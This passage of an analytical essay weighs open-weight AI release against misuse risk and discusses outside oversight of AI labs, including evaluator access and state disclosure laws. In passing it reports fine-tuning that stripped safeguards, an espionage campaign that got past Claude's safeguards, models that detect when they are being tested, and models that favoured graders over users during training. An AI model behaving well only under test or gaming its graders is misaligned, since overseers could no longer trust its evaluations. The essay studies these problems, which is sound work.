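The same abilities help people who protect computers. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), two security companies found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, for roughly half the cost. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records or security details to anyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. An open model may therefore be the best tool available to a small firm that can't get approval.

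Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. However, defenders can search their own systems first and with better access. Their main disadvantage is that many of them are slow to install repairs. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a widely used program and the maker repairs it within a week. A large bank may install the repair the next day, but a clinic with one part-time technician may take three months, during which anyone with the same model can attack it.

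The lag between closed and open models is valuable because it gives defenders with early access some months to prepare before everyone has the same abilities without the safeguards. This is an argument for delaying the release of weights, but not for withholding them permanently. It is weaker for biology, because defenders can't stop a new virus with a software update.

The safeguards on closed models can also fail. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that some labs let customers fine-tune closed models, and that researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. It concludes that restricting open weights misses the real problem. But a lab that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data or stop selling it. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported what Booz Allen calls the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. The spies used Anthropic's closed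 model, Claude, and its safeguards didn't stop them. But Anthropic found out and could close their accounts. If the spies had run an open model on their own computers, no lab would have been monitoring their use.

### Where the balance would tip

In terms of misuse, releasing a model's weights does more harm than good once the model gives many people a new ability to do serious damage and defenders can't adapt before the model reaches them. Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that AI had arguably not reached that point for the most extreme risks.

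By 2026 some people in the industry thought open models were close to giving dangerous abilities to people who lacked them, at least for hacking. In August Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Three days after Z.ai announced the delay, OpenAI's Greg Brockman publicly warned about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art. An article in Just Security argued for restricting Chinese models, partly because of their weak safeguards, but conceded that users can inspect open weights and run them on American hardware. Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face still favour openness. Most of these companies have money at stake, since OpenAI sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

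The tests suggest that an unskilled person with enough hardware can now download an open model that sometimes takes over a small, weakly defended company's network without further help. They don't show how many people will do this, and a well-run network with staff watching it is still much harder to attack. If open models remain four to seven months behind the best closed models, they should match GPT-6 Astra and break into AISI's hardest test network in the first half of 2027.

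Kimi K3.1 Pro is already an open model and nobody can withdraw it, so OpenAI would prevent little misuse by withholding a model of equal ability. It would prevent much more by withholding one as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI has treated its ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology since July 2025, as a precaution. CAISI judged the open model GLM-5.2 to be similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent, so some open models may already have reached the same level in biology. To confirm this, testers would have to measure whether novices with an open model get further in practical work than novices without one.

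*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, proposes that labs treat abilities separately. Labs would block everyone from using the most dangerous one, getting around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. They could offer some others, such as operating laboratory robots, at different levels of access. Closed labs can do this by checking who their customers are, but an open lab would have to remove any ability it wanted to restrict before release, which no known method does reliably. Governments also have limited options after a release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

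## Which kinds of openness help safety work and outside oversight

A lab can take a middle position between full openness and full secrecy by sharing what helps outsiders make AI safer or check the lab's conduct, while withholding what mainly makes models more capable. For example, it can publish its safety methods, test results and rules for releasing models but keep its weights and training methods secret.

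Bostrom reached a similar view in 2017, after weighing each kind of openness separately.

| What a lab shares | Bostrom's verdict | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | "Unambiguously good", if not too much else leaks out with them | Outsiders can contribute work and an independent view |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally welcome | Projects with widely attractive goals gain an advantage, and rivals trust each other more |
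| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare and governments can step in, but rivals may race harder |
| Science and source code | Less costly early than late | Near the end, close rivals leave no time to pause |

Safety work may not gain more from outsiders than other AI research does. Secrecy prevents outside experts from making a system safer, but also from making it more powerful, so the two effects could cancel out. Bostrom gives two reasons why they might not.

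One reason for outside oversight is that people probably deceive themselves more easily about their AI's safety than about its capability, because they get more objective feedback about capability. A team finds out the same day if its model can't write working code, but it may go months without learning that the model would deceive users in rare circumstances, so it needs an outside view more for safety.

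The other reason is that safety benefits everyone, while a lab's own staff gain more from a better product, so outsiders and their funders may be more willing to work on safety. Bostrom adds that the opposite is true for an exceptionally altruistic group, because less conscientious outsiders would dilute its efforts. OpenAI's founders saw themselves as such a group. If they were right, this second reason gave them little cause to be open, but the first still applied, since altruistic people can also misjudge their own work.

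### What outsiders have found with public weights

Bostrom offered no data on self-deception, but later work on an open model gives some support to his reasoning. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as it read different prompts. The classifier could distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use, and it correctly identified existing safety tests as tests.

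This shows that the model contains the information, not that it acts on it. But a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would falsely reassure its maker. Detecting a test does not help a model solve a maths problem that is too hard for it, so a high capability score is harder to fake than a high safety score.

A second finding concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model retrained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, retrained an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba in this way. They found a pattern of internal activity linked to the misbehaviour in one retrained copy, and suppressing that pattern in copies retrained on other bad data made them misbehave much less. This suggests that misbehaviour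 from different kinds of bad training can have a common cause inside the model, which a lab could look for.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time in its tests, but about 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran its own copy of the model, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference. The company did not establish what in the model's training caused it.

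Nguyen's and Soligo's teams needed the weights, because a customer of a closed model sees only its answers. CrowdStrike could have noticed the flawed code as an ordinary customer, but it needed the weights to trace the problem to the model itself. Researchers also discovered emergent misalignment largely by retraining OpenAI's closed GPT-4o through a paid service. Public weights are therefore most useful for finding out why a model misbehaves, and less necessary for noticing the misbehavior.

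Answering some important questions requires more than the finished weights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI on how models change during reinforcement learning. As training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over what users had asked for. Researchers can observe such a trend only with copies of the model saved at different stages of training, which few labs publish. Thousands of researchers can study open-weight models, but these are a few months behind the frontier, and only the few researchers with private access can study the newest ones.

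### When a safety method makes models more capable

Bostrom approved of sharing safety methods as long as doing so revealed little else. The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how hard that condition is to meet.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, described an influential version of a method for training AI on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the AI's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the AI was trained to behave in ways the model predicted the person would prefer. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

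OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, which often failed to follow instructions because it had only learned to continue text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT that year. Training AI to do what people want also made it much easier to sell, and ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into the field.

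Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers need to try simple methods before they can work on harder alignment problems. He also argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have come more abruptly once they noticed. This is plausible, but we can't check it because we can't observe how the years after 2017 would have gone without RLHF.

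A method can make each model safer and still increase the total danger. Suppose it reduces the chance that a model causes a serious accident from 10% to 6%, but makes models so profitable that a second lab decides to build one. The chance of at least one serious accident then rises from 10% to nearly 12%.

A lab should therefore decide whether to publish research more by how much it would help a rival that does not care about safety than by whether the lab calls it safety research. A test that detects deception would help such a rival very little, but a training method that makes models follow instructions would help it a great deal. Even a warning that contains no methods can lead rivals to speed up, as Ding's model shows.

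### Access for a few outsiders instead of publication

Labs can also show sensitive material to selected outsiders, who then publish their conclusions. Bostrom foresaw that labs might make some disclosures to particular audiences. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators working inside the company. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

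Anthropic's programme for independent evaluators began with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. OpenAI announced its own programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

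| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, copies saved during training, training data and monitoring records | A few models and their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and safety documents |
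| What the lab can redact | Material in categories set in advance, though Anthropic decides what falls in them | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | What staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

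The terms for METR at Anthropic come mostly from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), which quotes Anthropic. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The terms for Apollo come mainly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and those for Transluce from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

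OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit the next day, but it does less good when the finding is that a model tends to deceive people. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* similarly treats advance notice as the norm for security flaws that could soon cause harm and have a specific fix, and puts most bad model behaviour in a separate category.

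In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This supports Bostrom's belief that outsiders are useful, but fits his explanation less well. He expected labs to deceive themselves less about capability than about safety, and this disagreement was closer to one about capability, because the threshold concerns AI's ability to automate AI research.

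Readers can't fully check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October, and it said the details could "accelerate other AI developers". The middle position gives no clear answer here, because evidence of how much AI speeds up a lab's research can show a danger but is also useful to competitors.

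METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Redactions mattered less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. In that exercise, METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers, which evaluators can discuss without revealing as much about how a lab does its research.

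### Complaints about OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI's arrangement gives outsiders less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. No assessor can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a serious worry might not want to raise it through such a process.

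OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. METR will also be able to set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

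In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Outsiders can't yet tell who is correct, but they know about the dispute because Apollo had secured the right to describe the assessment's limits publicly. Transluce will also publish what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

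Under its terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and can take complaints there directly. This could matter more than anything Transluce publishes, because it gives the committee, which can stop a release, an outside view of the evidence without revealing anything to rivals.

The evaluators' own independence is also in doubt. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has also disclosed ties that might require an accountant to refuse an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

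Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, which address part of the criticism by ruling out a veto. But the point about authority still holds, because Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

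### What state laws require labs to disclose

Three American states, including California and New York, have passed laws requiring some openness from AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

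Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028. Its law is the first state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Kind of openness | Can the lab withdraw it? | Does it bind rivals? | Does it reveal methods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing papers, code or weights | It can stop publishing, but can't recall what is out | No | Papers and code do; weights reveal the finished model |
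| Giving evaluators access | Yes, subject to any contract | No, though several labs have made similar pledges | To the evaluators, but not to the public |
| Disclosure required by state law | No, only lawmakers or courts can end it | Yes, if they are large enough and the law covers them | Very little |

In a race between labs, the most important feature of a commitment to openness is whether it also binds rivals. A lab that volunteers information about its risks may lose customers to one that stays silent, but it loses fewer if both must disclose. Anthropic says that companies pledged to work with outside evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Such a pledge can encourage rivals to act together, but a lab that thinks it is falling behind can abandon a pledge more easily than it can break a law.

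The laws are weaker on what labs must say. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to pause training above a stated level of risk is much easier to violate than a statement that the company "may consider" a pause. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than a millionth of the valuation at which OpenAI was raising money this autumn.

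The 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025 left much to the companies' discretion. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Publishing frameworks lets outsiders notice such changes, but Stelling and colleagues point out that without a record of revisions and the reasons for them, it is hard to tell a sensible update from a retreat from earlier commitments.

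Independent audits could show whether a company follows its framework, which the public can't learn from the document alone. They will be useful only if auditors understand frontier models and can see enough of the company's records. The voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are an early test of both conditions, and Illinois will probably face the same disputes over redactions and conversations with staff.

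None of the three laws requires a lab to release its weights or training methods, so they create little of the risk that open models do. But they also don't help researchers make discoveries like those made on Llama and R1. That research still depends on labs choosing to publish their models or closed labs agreeing to give access.
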